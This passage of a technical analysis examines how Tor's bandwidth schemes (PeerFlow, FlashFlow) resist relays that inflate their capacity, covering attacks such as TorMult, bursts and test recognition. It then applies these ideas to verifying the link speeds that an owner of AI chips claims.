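A relay that carries much less traffic than expected goes on probation. It then has one measurement period to prove its capacity by sending dummy traffic to the measuring relays, which send it back. At the end, the authorities set the relay's capacity to the rate measured, up to the limit the relay reported. Probation helps an honest relay that had too few users by chance or because an attacker kept them away.

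New relays have no record for their peers to report, so PeerFlow gives them a rough starting weight from a bandwidth authority's test download. Sendner and colleagues object that this leaves PeerFlow open to inflation attacks on such tests. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the test isn't a security barrier. PeerFlow limits the damage by using new relays only in the middle position, and for only a small share of circuits, such as 5%, until other relays have measured them.

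### How much a cheater can still gain

Johnson and colleagues prove a limit on how far a relay's credited traffic can exceed the traffic it really exchanged. Let α be the cheater's share of the voting weight. As long as α is less than λ, the credited bytes are at most about

1/((1−λ−α)μ)

times the real ones. The cheater can save bandwidth by ignoring relays that don't measure, which gives the factor 1/μ. It can also ignore measuring relays with a share λ of the voting weight. Their estimates will be very low, but the authorities discard the lowest estimates anyway. Its own relays can file false reports too, which spares it real traffic with a further share α. With λ = 0.256, μ = 0.75 and α just below λ, the limit is 1/(0.488 × 0.75) = 2.73.

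That limit concerns bytes, and what the cheater wants is a larger share of the consensus weight than its share of the traffic. For this, Johnson and colleagues calculate an advantage factor of 4.52 for a cheater that has no voting weight yet (α = 0). It is the product of five smaller factors:

| What the cheater gains from | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sending or receiving traffic on only one side | | 2 |
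| Ignoring relays that don't measure | 1/0.75 | 1.33 |
| Ignoring relays whose low estimates the authorities discard | 1/(1 − 0.256) | 1.34 |
| Claiming spare capacity | 1 + 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Errors caused by the noise | 1/(1 − 0.01) | 1.01 |

The factor of 2 arises because an honest relay has to pass on what it receives. If it relays 1 gigabyte, it exchanges 2 gigabytes with its neighbours, 1 on each side, and gets credit for 1. A cheater can exchange 2 gigabytes on one side, pass nothing on and get credit for 2. Johnson and colleagues note that such a relay carries no Tor traffic, which clients would probably notice. Few cheaters could therefore keep up the full 4.52 for long without attracting attention. The calculation also assumes that honest relays get full credit for their own traffic.

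A cheater can gain more by waiting, because credited capacity later becomes voting weight. It inflates its capacity, waits for the authorities to update the votes, and then needs real traffic with fewer relays. If α came close to λ, the formula behind the 4.52 would give about 6.9. Johnson and colleagues simulated this feedback over many voting periods, without the effect of the noise. With no trusted relays, a cheater with up to 4% of the network's capacity stayed below an inflation factor of 4.6. Traudt and colleagues add that a cheater with more than 4% could eventually get an arbitrarily large share of the weight.

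Four percent is a small share. At its peak, KAX17 held several times that much of the entry and middle positions, and PeerFlow places no limit on a group that large unless the authorities trust some relays.

With trusted relays, the inflation factor can't exceed 2/τ. The cheater's best plan is to exchange all its traffic with the trusted relays. The authorities assume that these relays see only a fraction τ of its traffic, so they multiply by 1/τ, and one-sided traffic doubles the result again. If τ is 0.2, the limit is 10. An operator with a share φ of the capacity can then get at most

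(2φ/τ)/(1 + 2φ/τ)

of the total credited capacity, which is 9% for an operator with 1% and 62% for one with 16%. Trusting 20% of the network is less demanding than it may sound. In May 2015, the 60 largest relays held over 20% of the weight, and organisations close to the Tor Project ran many of the largest.

In their comparison of schemes, Traudt and colleagues use this factor of 10 for PeerFlow, 21.5 for EigenSpeed with the same share of trusted relays, and 177 for TorFlow. PeerFlow's figure is a mathematical limit on attacks of this kind, while the other two come from particular attacks that worked, and a better attack might exceed them.

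### Tests in simulation, and no adoption

PeerFlow also set weights more accurately than TorFlow in simulation. Johnson and colleagues ran both in the private network of 498 relays that they had used to attack TorFlow. On average, a relay's share of the weight differed from its share of the capacity by a factor of about 10 under TorFlow and 2.7 under PeerFlow. The network carried slightly less traffic with PeerFlow, a median of 427 MiB/s against 438 with TorFlow. It carried 484 when the weights matched the relays' capacities exactly. The PeerFlow prototype didn't include probation, so it may have underrated some relays.

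PeerFlow is slow, mainly because of the noise. A relay has to exchange enough traffic with the measuring relays to make the noise comparatively small, and a slow relay takes a long time to do that. Using Tor's traffic records from January 2015, Johnson and colleagues estimated that relays with half of the network's capacity would need at most 28 hours. Relays with 96.8% of the capacity would need up to 14 days, and the slowest relays would need longer.

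Tor's developers considered both schemes. gk (2014) posted a link to EigenSpeed's code in *Decentralized measurement for network load balancing*, a ticket in Tor's bug tracker. The ticket was still open in May 2017, when cypherpunks (2017) added a link to the PeerFlow paper. That October, a researcher asked on the developers' mailing list whether Tor planned to implement PeerFlow. teor (2017) replied in *metrics* that PeerFlow was one of several "contenders" to replace the old scanners, but knew of no follow-up research or implementation. The developers wanted to stabilise the existing system first.

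Tor eventually replaced TorFlow with sbws, another outside scanner. In 2023, Sendner and colleagues still listed EigenSpeed and PeerFlow among the alternatives "in the literature". Tor has never used PeerFlow, so no real attacker has had a reason to look for a way around its limits.

### A link without a witness

PeerFlow can limit the effect of a false claim by two colluding relays, C and D, because other relays also count their own traffic with them. If C claims to have carried 10,000 gigabytes, honest relays should have exchanged a large part of it with C, and their counts show that they did not. C and D can still report a transfer between themselves that never happened, but the authorities give their reports very little weight.

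Two AI chips with one owner have no independent neighbours, so EigenSpeed, which only compares relays with one another, would have nothing to check their reported speed against. For a single link, its matrix would have only two nonzero entries, both equal to whatever speed x the owner chose to report. Each chip would get x/2x, or half of the weight, whether x was 1 or 1,000.

PeerFlow's formula fails too. Its proof requires α to be less than λ, which can't usefully be more than a half, but α is 1 here because the owner controls every report. Discarding the highest and lowest reports would leave only other reports from the same owner. Adding chips wouldn't change this, because in a group of 128, the owner could make every chip's reports on the other 127 agree.

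Auditing signed logs has the same problem. Johnson and colleagues consider PeerReview, an auditing system in which witnesses check the logs, but nobody can tell which witnesses to trust when an attacker can add unlimited fake members. Two chips can produce valid signatures on matching records of data that never crossed the link.

PeerFlow's trusted relays are its only protection with a plausible counterpart between two chips, which would be a component on the link that counts traffic and that the owner can't alter. Bandwidth puzzles are meant to work without such a component. Both ends must answer timed questions about the data they claim to have exchanged.

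## Can a verifier make a relay show its full capacity?

A verifier can make a relay show its full capacity for half a minute if the verifier can send data faster than the relay can handle and the relay's software takes part in the test. In FlashFlow, which Traudt and colleagues proposed but Tor has not adopted, several machines flood the relay with random data, the relay has to send the data back, and the verifier counts what returns. Apart from measurement error, a cheating relay can make its capacity look at most a third larger than what it shows during the test.

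### How a measurement runs

A FlashFlow team consists of a bandwidth authority, which gives the instructions, and a few measurers, which are machines that the authority trusts. The team measures a relay in six steps:

1. The authority connects to the relay and proves its identity with a key that the relay can look up in the consensus. It also sends the public keys of its measurers. The relay refuses all other measurers and accepts each team only once per measurement period, normally a day. Without these checks, anyone could flood a relay and call it a measurement.
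2. The measurers open 160 connections to the relay between them. On each one they build a circuit that ends at the relay.
3. For 30 seconds, the measurers fill cells with random bytes and send them as fast as their share of the team's bandwidth allows. A cell is the 514-byte unit in which Tor carries traffic.
4. The relay decrypts each cell and returns the result on the same circuit.
5. Each measurer counts the bytes that come back every second and checks a random sample of the cells. Meanwhile, the relay keeps serving clients at a limited rate, and reports how much client traffic it forwarded each second.
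6. For each second, the authority adds up the measurers' counts and an allowance for client traffic. The median of the 30 sums is the relay's estimated capacity.

The relay has to decrypt the cells because it does the same for its users, and its processor may be slower than its internet connection. Traudt and colleagues found that a Tor relay in their lab reached 1.25 gigabits per second before it fully occupied one processor core. Tor does most of its work on a single core, so a faster connection would not have helped. If FlashFlow let relays return cells unchanged, it would overrate those with slow processors.

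The team needs many connections because a single one can't fill a long path. A computer can send only a limited amount of data before the other side confirms receipt. Filling a 1-gigabit path with a round trip of 118 milliseconds, which Traudt and colleagues take as typical of the internet, requires 14.1 MiB in transit at once. Their Linux machines limited each connection's buffers to 4 MiB for receiving and 6 MiB for sending. The researchers therefore added connections until every measurer had reached its maximum speed. The last to do so, a machine in Bangalore, needed 160 connections.

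The test lasts 30 seconds because, of the four durations tried (10, 20, 30 and 60 seconds), that one gave the narrowest range of results, from 0.84 to 1.01 times the relay's true capacity. The estimate is a median, so a relay has to keep up its speed for about half of the test, and a spike in the first second barely affects it.

### What a relay gains by lying about its clients

The measurers see their own traffic come back, but they can't see the relay's traffic with its clients. The authority depends on the relay to report that traffic, so it limits how much reported traffic it will accept.

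During a test, client traffic may make up at most a fraction r of everything the relay forwards. If x is the measurement traffic in a given second and y is the client traffic, then y can be at most r(x + y), which is the same as x × r/(1 − r). The authority credits the relay with

x + min(y, x × r/(1 − r))

Traudt and colleagues set r at 0.25. Suppose a relay can forward 100 megabits per second and has plenty of clients. If it is honest, it gives 75 to the measurers and 25 to the clients. The limit on client traffic is 75 × 0.25/0.75 = 25, so the authority counts all the client traffic the relay reports and credits the relay with 100.

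A cheating relay drops its clients for 30 seconds, returns 100 megabits per second to the measurers and claims a huge amount of client traffic. The authority cuts the claim to 100 × 0.25/0.75 = 33 and credits the relay with 133. No other false report about clients does better. The credited total is never more than x/(1 − r), and x can't exceed the relay's capacity, so the inflation factor is at most

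1/(1 − r) = 1/0.75 = 1.33

Setting r to zero would remove this gain, but every relay would have to stop serving clients during its test. A larger r spares more clients and lets cheaters gain more:

| r | Load above which a test slows an honest relay's clients | Largest inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% of capacity | 1.11 |
| 25% | 25% of capacity | 1.33 |
| 50% | 50% of capacity | 2 |
| 75% | 75% of capacity | 4 |

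Even a cheater's 1.33-fold advantage is small compared with what the other schemes allow. An operator with 16% of the network's capacity, roughly KAX17's estimated share of the entry position, could get about 20% of the weight. The corresponding limit for PeerFlow was 62%, with a fifth of the network trusted. But the 1.33 figure covers only cheating within a single test. A relay can gain more if it has its full capacity only during tests or shares a machine with other relays.

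### Catching forged cells

A relay could also try to cheat on the measurement traffic. It might skip the decryption to save processor time, or make up cells and send them without waiting for the real ones. It can't guess the right contents, because they depend on random bytes that the measurer has just generated, so a forged cell will fail if the measurer checks it.

To save work, the measurer checks each cell with a probability p of only 1 in 100,000. A relay that forges k cells escapes with a probability of

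(1 − p)^k

An online copy of the paper prints the exponent as −k, which must be a mistake, since it would give a probability above 1.

At 1 gigabit per second, a relay returns 30 gigabits in 30 seconds, or about 7.3 million cells. If it forges 1% of them (73,000), it escapes detection with a probability of 0.99999^73,000, or 48%. If it forges 10%, it escapes about 0.07% of the time. Forging 1% of the cells would therefore raise the estimate by only about 1%, while the relay would risk failing the measurement about half the time.

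The same checks are much weaker against slow relays, because they return fewer cells. At 10 megabits per second, the total is about 73,000, and the measurer checks fewer than one of them on average:

| Share of cells forged | Chance of escaping at 1 gigabit per second | Chance of escaping at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 10% | 0.07% | 93% |
| 100% | practically zero | 48% |

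A slow relay could therefore forge every cell and still pass about half the time. Tor proposal 316, by Traudt and colleagues, turns FlashFlow into a specification for Tor's developers and describes a version that can check cells far more often. The measurer divides the cells into groups of N and checks one at a random place in each group. With N = 125, it checks 584 of the 73,000 cells from a 10-megabit relay. If the relay forges just one cell in every group, it escapes detection with probability (124/125)^584, or 0.9%. Relays slower than this could cheat more easily, but Traudt and colleagues accept that because those relays would gain very little weight in absolute terms.

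The measurer could also check every returned cell without storing what it had sent. After Traudt and colleagues posted the proposal on Tor's developers' mailing list in April 2020, the developer Nick Mathewson suggested generating the cells from a secret key with a pseudorandom function, which produces a long stream that looks random to anyone without the key. The measurer could regenerate the stream whenever it needed to compare it with the returned cells.

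Traudt (2020), in *Update to Proposal 316*, called this a good idea but worried about the measurer's processor. In an earlier prototype, a measurer had used all of its processing power while a relay on the same type of machine still had some to spare. When the developers met that October, they still listed the change among the easy ones and proposed assuming that such generators could be made as fast as necessary.

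### Why the measurers need almost three times the relay's capacity

If a team sends a relay 500 megabits per second and gets all of it back, the relay's capacity could be 500 megabits per second or 5,000. The team needs more bandwidth than the relay to find its limit, so FlashFlow reserves much more than the relay is expected to have.

Traudt and colleagues found the necessary margin by trying multiples from 1.5 to 2.5 on relays of known capacity. The smallest that never gave a result below 80% of the true capacity was 2.25. A measurer with a 1-gigabit connection may not get 1 gigabit per second through to a distant relay, because lost packets and long round trips slow the transfer.

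The team also has to know when its margin was too small, although it doesn't know the relay's true capacity. FlashFlow handles this with a second factor, based on how far an adequate measurement can be off. Traudt and colleagues allow a result to be up to 20% too low (ε₁ = 0.20) or 5% too high (ε₂ = 0.05). For a relay with an expected capacity of z₀, the team reserves f × z₀, where

f = 2.25 × (1 + ε₂)/(1 − ε₁)

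The paper gives f as 2.84. With the values above, the formula gives 2.95, which is also the value of f used in the paper's test of several relays at once. An ε₂ of 0.01 would give 2.84. The proposal leaves out the second factor and recommends 2.25.

Suppose the team expects 100 megabits per second and reserves 295. It accepts a result only if the result is below 105 (295 × 0.80/2.25). A relay too fast to measure with 295 should still return at least 105, so a lower result means the team reserved enough. If the relay has been upgraded and returns 180, the team rejects the result, doubles its expectation to 200 and measures again with 591 megabits per second. It now accepts anything below 210.

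For a relay without an earlier estimate, the team starts by assuming the 75th-percentile capacity of existing relays, which was 51 megabits per second in June 2019. One measurement should then be enough for about three in four new relays, and the others need a second or third.

The measurers are easier to test, because they have no reason to cheat. They exchange traffic with one another for 60 seconds, and the authority takes the median speed. If that figure is too low, measuring the network takes longer, but the results are just as accurate.

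### Accuracy, speed and cost

Traudt and colleagues tested FlashFlow's accuracy over the internet with a relay in California and four measurers, in California, Washington, Bangalore and Amsterdam. They set the relay's limit to 10, 250, 500 or 750 megabits per second, or left it unlimited, and measured it with every combination of measurers that had enough bandwidth. They repeated each test seven times over 24 hours. In 95% of the tests, the result was within 11% of the true capacity. All but one of the results (99.8%) were between 20% too low and 5% too high.

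The researchers knew the true capacities because they owned the relay. They had loaded it with traffic from increasing numbers of simulated clients and read the highest rate from the relay's own records. A verifier can't do this with a relay it doesn't trust. All the tests used the same relay machine in one data centre, so the figures show how precise the method can be under good conditions. In a harder test, which measured several relays on that machine at once, one result was 78% of the true capacity.

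The team also measured a relay that had been serving real Tor users for 60 days. It carried about 50 megabits per second of client traffic and had a limit of 250. With r set at 0.1, the relay cut its client traffic to 25 during the test, as intended, and restored it immediately afterwards.

In a simulation based on Tor's public records, three measurers with 1 gigabit per second each could measure the whole network of July 2019 in about 5 hours. A rough calculation gives nearly the same time. The relays had a combined capacity of 608 gigabits per second, and measuring them takes 2.84 times that, or 1,727 gigabits per second, spread over many tests. The three measurers supply 3 gigabits per second at a time, so they need 576 rounds of 30 seconds, or 4.8 hours. TorFlow needed at least two days, and sbws now takes far longer.

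The network has grown since then. At the 1,338 gigabits per second listed in 2026, the same calculation gives 10.6 hours. The proposal allows 60 seconds per test instead of 30, to leave time for setting up connections, and this would double the total to about 21 hours. A team of this size could barely measure every relay once a day.

This speed requires a lot of traffic. A complete round in 2019 would have sent up to 2.3 terabytes through the relays, more than a hundred times what an sbws web server handles in a day. Each authority would also need its own team. The load on a single relay is lighter, at most 3.75 gigabytes received and returned per test, even at 1 gigabit per second.

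Better estimates would also improve Tor for its users. Traudt and colleagues compared FlashFlow with TorFlow in Shadow, using a private network of 328 relays, about 5% the size of the real one. The share of the total weight that went to the wrong relays was 4% with FlashFlow and 29% with TorFlow. An error of 4% would mean, for example, that two equally fast relays had 54% and 46% of the weight. With FlashFlow's weights, the median download of a 1 MiB file took 29% less time, and the median timeout rate fell from 5% to zero.

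FlashFlow still underestimated the simulated network's total capacity by 14%. This underestimate affects the weights much less, because they depend only on each relay's share of the total, and errors in the same direction partly cancel. However, FlashFlow was compared with TorFlow, and its gain over sbws may be smaller.

### Objections from Tor's developers

FlashFlow would be harder for Tor to introduce than a new scanner, because every relay needs new software before a team can measure it and operators would have to accept regular floods of traffic. The proposal is therefore to start with relays whose operators volunteer and measure them from a single 1-gigabit machine. Later experiments would show whether FlashFlow's results should replace those of sbws or only give sbws a better starting figure than the relays' own reports.

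Mathewson's main objections were about users' privacy. During a test, a busy relay slows its clients down. Someone who sees a user's connection and a relay slow down at the same time could guess that the connection runs through that relay. Hostile measurers could cause such slowdowns on purpose.

Traudt answered that each authority would run its own measurers or have people it trusts run them, and that a relay using less than a quarter of its capacity would not have to slow anyone down. For busier relays, he suggested testing weekly instead of daily. He also suggested dividing the network into ten groups and having all relays in a group limit their client traffic for the same 36 minutes, so that an observer would learn only which group a relay belonged to. He added that an attacker able to watch every relay that closely could already use the natural changes in their speed.

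Mathewson also objected to FlashFlow having relays report their client traffic every second, since Tor had earlier decided that even much coarser figures revealed too much to publish. Traudt replied that only the authorities would receive these reports and that the published results would not include them. The compromise reached at the October meeting was for each relay to report a single total after the test, which the authority would divide by 30. This might make the estimate slightly less accurate.

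These reports also let a relay inflate its capacity by a third. Dropping them would solve both problems, but the authority would underrate an honest, busy relay by up to 25% unless the relay stopped serving clients during the test.

The first version of the proposal used special cells outside Tor's normal circuits. teor, who reviewed it in detail, recommended real circuits, which would automatically use Tor's current encryption and avoid a special mode that attackers might exploit. Traudt made this change in the revision. teor also worried that the authorities would have to communicate with one another, though Tor tries to keep them independent. Traudt explained that each could work out the timetable by itself.

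His answer was weaker when teor asked what would happen if the bottleneck was elsewhere, such as at an internet provider between the measurers and the relay. Measurers in different places would help, and the authority might use the highest of several recent results. But a test like this always measures the slowest part of the path, which may not be the relay.

Mathewson added the revised text to Tor's collection of specifications, but this only put the proposal on record. When the developers met in October 2020, they had no automatic way to tell whether the network still worked properly after a change. They were also introducing sbws one authority at a time, and feared that if they added FlashFlow as well, they would not be able to tell which system had caused a fault. The meeting notes leave open how to combine FlashFlow's results with those for relays that don't support it. The proposal's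 status was still "Draft" in a copy from 22 February 2026.

### What the returned data proves

The 1.33 limit therefore comes from analysis and has never been tested against attackers on the live network. The limit relies on the verifier creating new random data, sending it to the relay and getting it back on its own machines. A relay can't return data it hasn't received, so the returned bytes show how much it both received and sent.

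Apart from the limited claim about client traffic, a relay can't raise its result by inventing a figure, as it could with TorFlow, or by adjusting the timing of its replies, as it could in a packet-pair test. The measurers also don't need to disguise themselves, because a relay that recognises the test still has to carry the data.

The verifier can draw these conclusions because the path it measures starts and ends at its own machines. The result doesn't show how fast the relay can exchange data with any particular neighbour. If two relays report a fast connection between them, FlashFlow can measure how fast each exchanges data with the measurers, but the test data never has to cross that connection.

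The test also does not show that the relay carries traffic for real users. A relay could return every measurement cell, drop all of its clients' traffic and still receive an accurate estimate of its capacity. Traudt and colleagues acknowledge this and expect such behaviour to be easy to notice, but leave its detection to later work. To look for it, the proposal suggests sending an ordinary stream through the relay and comparing the stream's speed before, during and after the test.

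## Can capacity be present only while it is tested?

Capacity can easily be present only during a test, because most tests are short. A FlashFlow team would measure a relay for 30 seconds a day, or 0.035% of the time. A prover can exploit this by sharing one machine or link among many identities, sending a short burst, or clearing other traffic when it recognises a test. A verifier can respond by simultaneously testing everything that might share capacity, testing for longer than a burst can last, and choosing times that the prover can't predict.

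### One server behind many relays

If ten relays run on one server, each can pass a speed test with the server's full bandwidth, as long as no two tests overlap. Sendner and colleagues turned this into an attack called TorMult, which has two versions.

In C-TorMult, the attacker runs n relays as separate programs on one server. A filter detects packets from the bandwidth authorities, whose addresses are public. When the first packet of a test arrives, the server drops its users' traffic and gives the tested relay all its bandwidth and processing power. A single relay can also favour tests this way, but C-TorMult gets the same server's capacity counted n times, once for each relay.

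In D-TorMult, the relays run on several cheap servers behind a router that the attacker controls. The router sends test traffic to one fast, dedicated server and leaves users' traffic on the cheap ones, so the relays can keep serving and spying on users during a test.

Tor's research safety board turned down a request to try the attack on the live network, so Sendner and colleagues built a private one from virtual machines. It had three directory authorities, five exits, two clients and one copy of sbws. The baseline was a single relay that dropped its users' traffic, which measured about 25 MB/s. With C-TorMult, five relays on one machine each measured at least that much, and their total was slightly more than five times the baseline. The researchers attributed the excess to a few unlucky baseline measurements.

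In its list of contributions, the paper claims a factor close to n × N for D-TorMult, where n is the number of relays on each server and N is the number of servers, but in the abstract and conclusion it claims nearly half of that. The results support the lower figure. With six relays on each of three servers, n × N is 18, and the relays' measured total was 204 MB/s, or 8.2 times the baseline. (The paper attributes this total to 16 relays, although the set-up had 18. Half of either number is close to 8.2.) The dedicated server could carry up to 50 MB/s, and the total is only 4.1 times that limit. Sendner and colleagues blame the losses on the router and the encrypted tunnels between the machines.

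### Ten servers for half of Tor's traffic

The attack weakens when two relays on the same server are tested at once, because they have to share its bandwidth. To find out how often this would happen, Sendner and colleagues examined tests of relays in a real family of 120, using three months of bandwidth authorities' files from 2022. The files record only when each test ended, so the researchers estimated that each test lasted 39 seconds. They gave each relay full credit for a test on its own and half credit for one that overlapped with another.

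| Relays on one server | Estimated inflation factor |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.91 |
| 20 | 19.16 |
| 30 | 28.03 |
| 120 | 92.52 |

Tests rarely overlap because a few scanners must measure about 7,000 relays. Even with 120 relays on a server, the attacker gets 77% of the theoretical maximum.

Sendner and colleagues used these figures to estimate what it would take to attract half of Tor's traffic. In 2022, all relays together advertised about 678 gigabits per second, so the attacker would have to add as much again. The curve they fitted to their results gives a factor of about 86 for 109 relays on a server. Ten such servers with 100 MB/s each would therefore appear to provide

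10 × 100 MB/s × 86 = 86,000 MB/s, or 688 gigabits per second.

Their true capacity would be 8 gigabits per second, about 1.2% of the existing network's.

This estimate is much more speculative than the experiment with five relays. It assumes that every relay gets credit for its server's full 100 MB/s, but a single sbws download on the live network can't measure much more than 11 MB/s, so most of the credit would have to come from false reports by the relays. Somebody would probably notice 1,090 new relays with similar speeds. But an attacker could aim for less than half of the network, and a factor of 28 from 30 relays on one server would already be a large gain.

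Sendner and colleagues suggest that TorMult could multiply the factor of 177 that Johnson and colleagues found for a single relay, but they didn't test the combination. The product would be hard to interpret, because the factor of 177 compares a relay's weight with the user traffic it carries, while TorMult's factor compares credited bandwidth with a server's bandwidth.

### Recognising a test in a three-relay circuit

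TorMult works only if the attacker can recognise tests. Sendner and colleagues found that a relay could probably recognise them from packet patterns, even in the middle of a three-relay circuit, where it can't see the scanner's address.

They ran a relay on the live network and imitated sbws by downloading files of 16 to 100 megabytes through it, in three-relay circuits. They recorded the packet headers of these downloads and of ordinary users' traffic, and masked the addresses and port numbers. They trained a neural network to tell test packets from user packets by the rest of the header and the time since the previous packet. A second program combined the results for five consecutive packets. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed tests and false alarms, was above 99%. It needed less than half a millisecond, so an attacker could redirect almost the whole download.

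This probably overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers trained it on roughly equal amounts of test and user traffic, while a real relay handles far more user traffic than test traffic. The recordings contained 747 test flows (sequences of packets between the same two addresses), while a fifth of the user traffic alone contained about 1.6 million. If the method wrongly flagged 1% of those, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms, or about 21 for every test. An attacker could avoid many of them by waiting for more packets, since a test has to transfer a lot of data. A verifier therefore shouldn't rely on hiding its tests.

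In FlashFlow, the measuring team announces each test, and in Traudt and colleagues' proposal the relay may decline it. Sendner and colleagues object that relays on one server could use this right to keep their tests from overlapping. A team could treat repeated refusals as failed tests, but this would sometimes punish a relay that had a good reason to refuse.

Traudt and colleagues argue that a 30-second test leaves a relay little time to adjust its capacity. This holds if the operator has to rent a faster connection or start another machine, but a TorMult attacker only has to redirect packets, which takes milliseconds.

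### Testing identities at the same time

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) uses that name for one party posing as many, and shows why a verifier has to test bandwidth simultaneously when this may be happening. A remote verifier knows each party only by an identity, such as a public key. Unless someone trustworthy vouches for the identities, the verifier can tell that two of them belong to different parties only if they do something together that one party could not do alone.

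Suppose a verifier wants each identity to show a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second, and tests identity A before identity B. A prover with a single 1-gigabit connection can use it to answer for A, then for B, and then for any number of other identities in turn. If the verifier tests A and B at the same time, the prover needs 2 gigabits per second.

Douceur calls this problem "insurmountable" for bandwidth and computing speed, but not for storage. A verifier can give each identity a large random file and keep asking for excerpts from it. The disk space that holds one identity's file can't also hold another's, so the identities compete for space even if the verifier questions them on different days. They compete for bandwidth only when they are tested at the same time.

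Simultaneous tests don't prove that the identities are separate either, because someone with 5 gigabits per second can still pose as five parties with 1 gigabit per second each. A verifier that only needs to measure total bandwidth can accept this, since the full 5 gigabits per second exist.

Testing all of Tor at once would take far too much bandwidth to be practical. The network's 2026 capacity is 1,338 gigabits per second, and FlashFlow's margin requires measurers to have 2.84 times the capacity they test, so they would need about 3,800 gigabits per second. That is more than a thousand times the bandwidth of the three-machine team in the FlashFlow paper.

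Traudt and colleagues therefore suggest measuring relays in pairs, and only those suspected of sharing a connection. If two relays reach 1 gigabit per second each when measured alone, but only 0.5 each when measured together, they are sharing a connection. The team would link all relays found to share a connection and divide its capacity among them. Six relays on one 1-gigabit server would get about 0.17 gigabits per second each.

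They didn't try this on cheating relays. They did measure two, four and eight relays at once on one machine, but the machine had enough bandwidth for all of them. The eight slowest relays measured between 93% and 105% of their true capacity. So simultaneous measurement can be accurate, which is necessary for catching relays that share capacity, but the team still has to know which relays to measure together.

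The network's 10,300 relays form about 53 million pairs, so a team can't test them all. Sendner and colleagues list some clues for choosing pairs, such as relays with the same address, the same uptime or the same version of Tor. Old test results could also help, if both relays in a pair slowed down whenever their tests overlapped. To find those overlaps, the bandwidth authorities would have to start recording and sharing each test's start time. A single authority could then test both relays in a suspected pair at the same time, since it already runs several tests in parallel.

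Many honest relays would match the same clues, because an operator needs several relays to use all the processor cores of a large server. A contributor to the Tor forum thread *New constraint* estimates that a server with a 10-gigabit connection needs 80 to 128 relays. Tor used to allow only two relays per internet address, mainly to prevent Sybil attacks. In 2023 it raised the limit to four and then to eight to make better use of servers (Koppen 2023, *8 relays pers IP address are allowed from now*), so a TorMult server with 109 relays now needs 14 addresses instead of 55. Sharing a server is a problem only if the relays receive more credit in total than the server can support, and a verifier can check this only by loading them all at once.

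### Bursts

Even if every relay has its own connection, the connection may be fast only for a short time. Some internet providers let a customer exceed the normal rate for a while before they slow the connection down. Suppose a provider guarantees a sustained rate s, allows a peak rate P, and gives the customer an allowance of B bits above the sustained rate. The burst then lasts

B/(P − s) seconds.

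With a sustained rate of 0.1 gigabits per second, a peak of 1 and an allowance of 18 gigabits, the burst lasts 20 seconds. FlashFlow takes the median of 30 one-second measurements. Twenty of them would be at the peak rate, so the result would be ten times the relay's sustained rate. If the allowance were 9 gigabits, the burst would end after 10 seconds and the median would equal the sustained rate. Traudt and colleagues therefore expect FlashFlow to find the sustained rate when the provider's limit takes effect within 15 seconds, half the length of the test.

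A longer test reduces the error. If a test of T seconds outlasts the burst, the average rate is

s + B/T.

In the example with 18 gigabits, the average rate is 0.7 gigabits per second over 30 seconds, 0.13 over ten minutes and 0.105 over an hour. The verifier therefore needs an hour to get within 5% of the sustained rate. Testing a true 1-gigabit relay for that long would transfer 450 gigabytes in each direction, 120 times as much as FlashFlow's 30-second test.

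Several short tests aren't always a good substitute for one long test. Traudt and colleagues expect the median of tests at different times to even out bursts that occur because other customers happen to be idle. But an allowance set by the provider can build up again between tests. In the example, an idle relay would recover its 18 gigabits in three minutes, so it could reach the peak rate in a surprise test every hour.

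### Secret random schedules

Surprise tests are more useful against a prover that has its full capacity only part of the time, for example because it rents a fast connection for a few hours a day. In FlashFlow, the bandwidth authorities would jointly generate a secret random number for each day and use it to schedule the tests. Traudt and colleagues divide the day into 1,440 one-minute slots. The authorities would test a relay in separate random slots, and Tor would use the median of their results.

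Suppose there are n tests, with n odd, and the prover has its full capacity during a fraction q of the slots. If it can't predict or react to the tests, each one finds the full capacity with probability q. The prover gets full credit if more than half of the tests do, which has the probability

Σ C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k), added up from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. For five tests and q = 0.3, the prover has to pass three, four or five:

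10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.132 + 0.028 + 0.002 = 0.163

So it passes about 16% of the time. The number of tests makes a large difference:

| Time at full capacity | Passes with 1 test | Passes with 5 tests | Passes with 15 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 95% |

If a prover must pass a majority of tests, adding tests makes it less likely to succeed when it has full capacity less than half of the time, but more likely to succeed when it has full capacity more than half of the time. A majority is therefore too lenient if the claim is that the capacity is always there. Requiring the prover to pass all five tests would reduce the last prover's chance from 84% to 17%, but an honest prover that fails 5% of tests because of ordinary network trouble would then pass only 77% of the time.

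The calculation also assumes that the prover learns nothing useful from earlier tests, which isn't true of FlashFlow. Each authority tests a relay once a day, and the relay knows when it has been tested. With five authorities, a relay could keep its full capacity until the third test and then reduce it until the next day. On average, the third of five random tests comes halfway through the day, so the relay would pass every day while having its full capacity only half of the time. Traudt and colleagues acknowledge that a relay can provide less capacity once a majority has measured it, and rely on the short measurement period to limit the damage. Authorities could prevent this by deciding separately for each slot whether to test, so that a relay that had just passed was as likely as any other to be tested next.

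A secret schedule does little against TorMult, because the server can react after a test has begun. The server may have only a tenth of the bandwidth that its relays claim in total, but each relay still has the full amount it claims whenever it is tested alone.

### Seventy-two chips

An owner of AI chips could use the same tricks on a larger scale. Suppose an owner declares 72 chips and claims that any two can exchange data at 1 terabit (1,000 gigabits) per second. Assume for now that the verifier has a test that forces data to cross the link between two chips.

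The 72 chips form 72 × 71/2 = 2,556 pairs. Testing one pair at a time, at 30 seconds each, would take 21.3 hours. But the verifier can test 36 pairs at once and then pair the chips differently for the next round, as in a round-robin tournament. With four chips, the rounds would be A–B and C–D, then A–C and B–D, then A–D and B–C. With 72 chips, 71 rounds of 30 seconds cover every pair in 35.5 minutes.

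Testing 36 pairs at once saves time and also shows whether the links are fast when all the chips use them together, as they would when training a large model. Suppose all 72 chips connect through a switch that can carry only 4 terabits per second in total. If the verifier tests one pair at a time, every pair reaches the claimed 1 terabit per second and the owner passes all 2,556 tests. If it tests 36 pairs at once, each pair gets only 4/36, or about 0.11, terabits per second, a ninth of the claimed rate.

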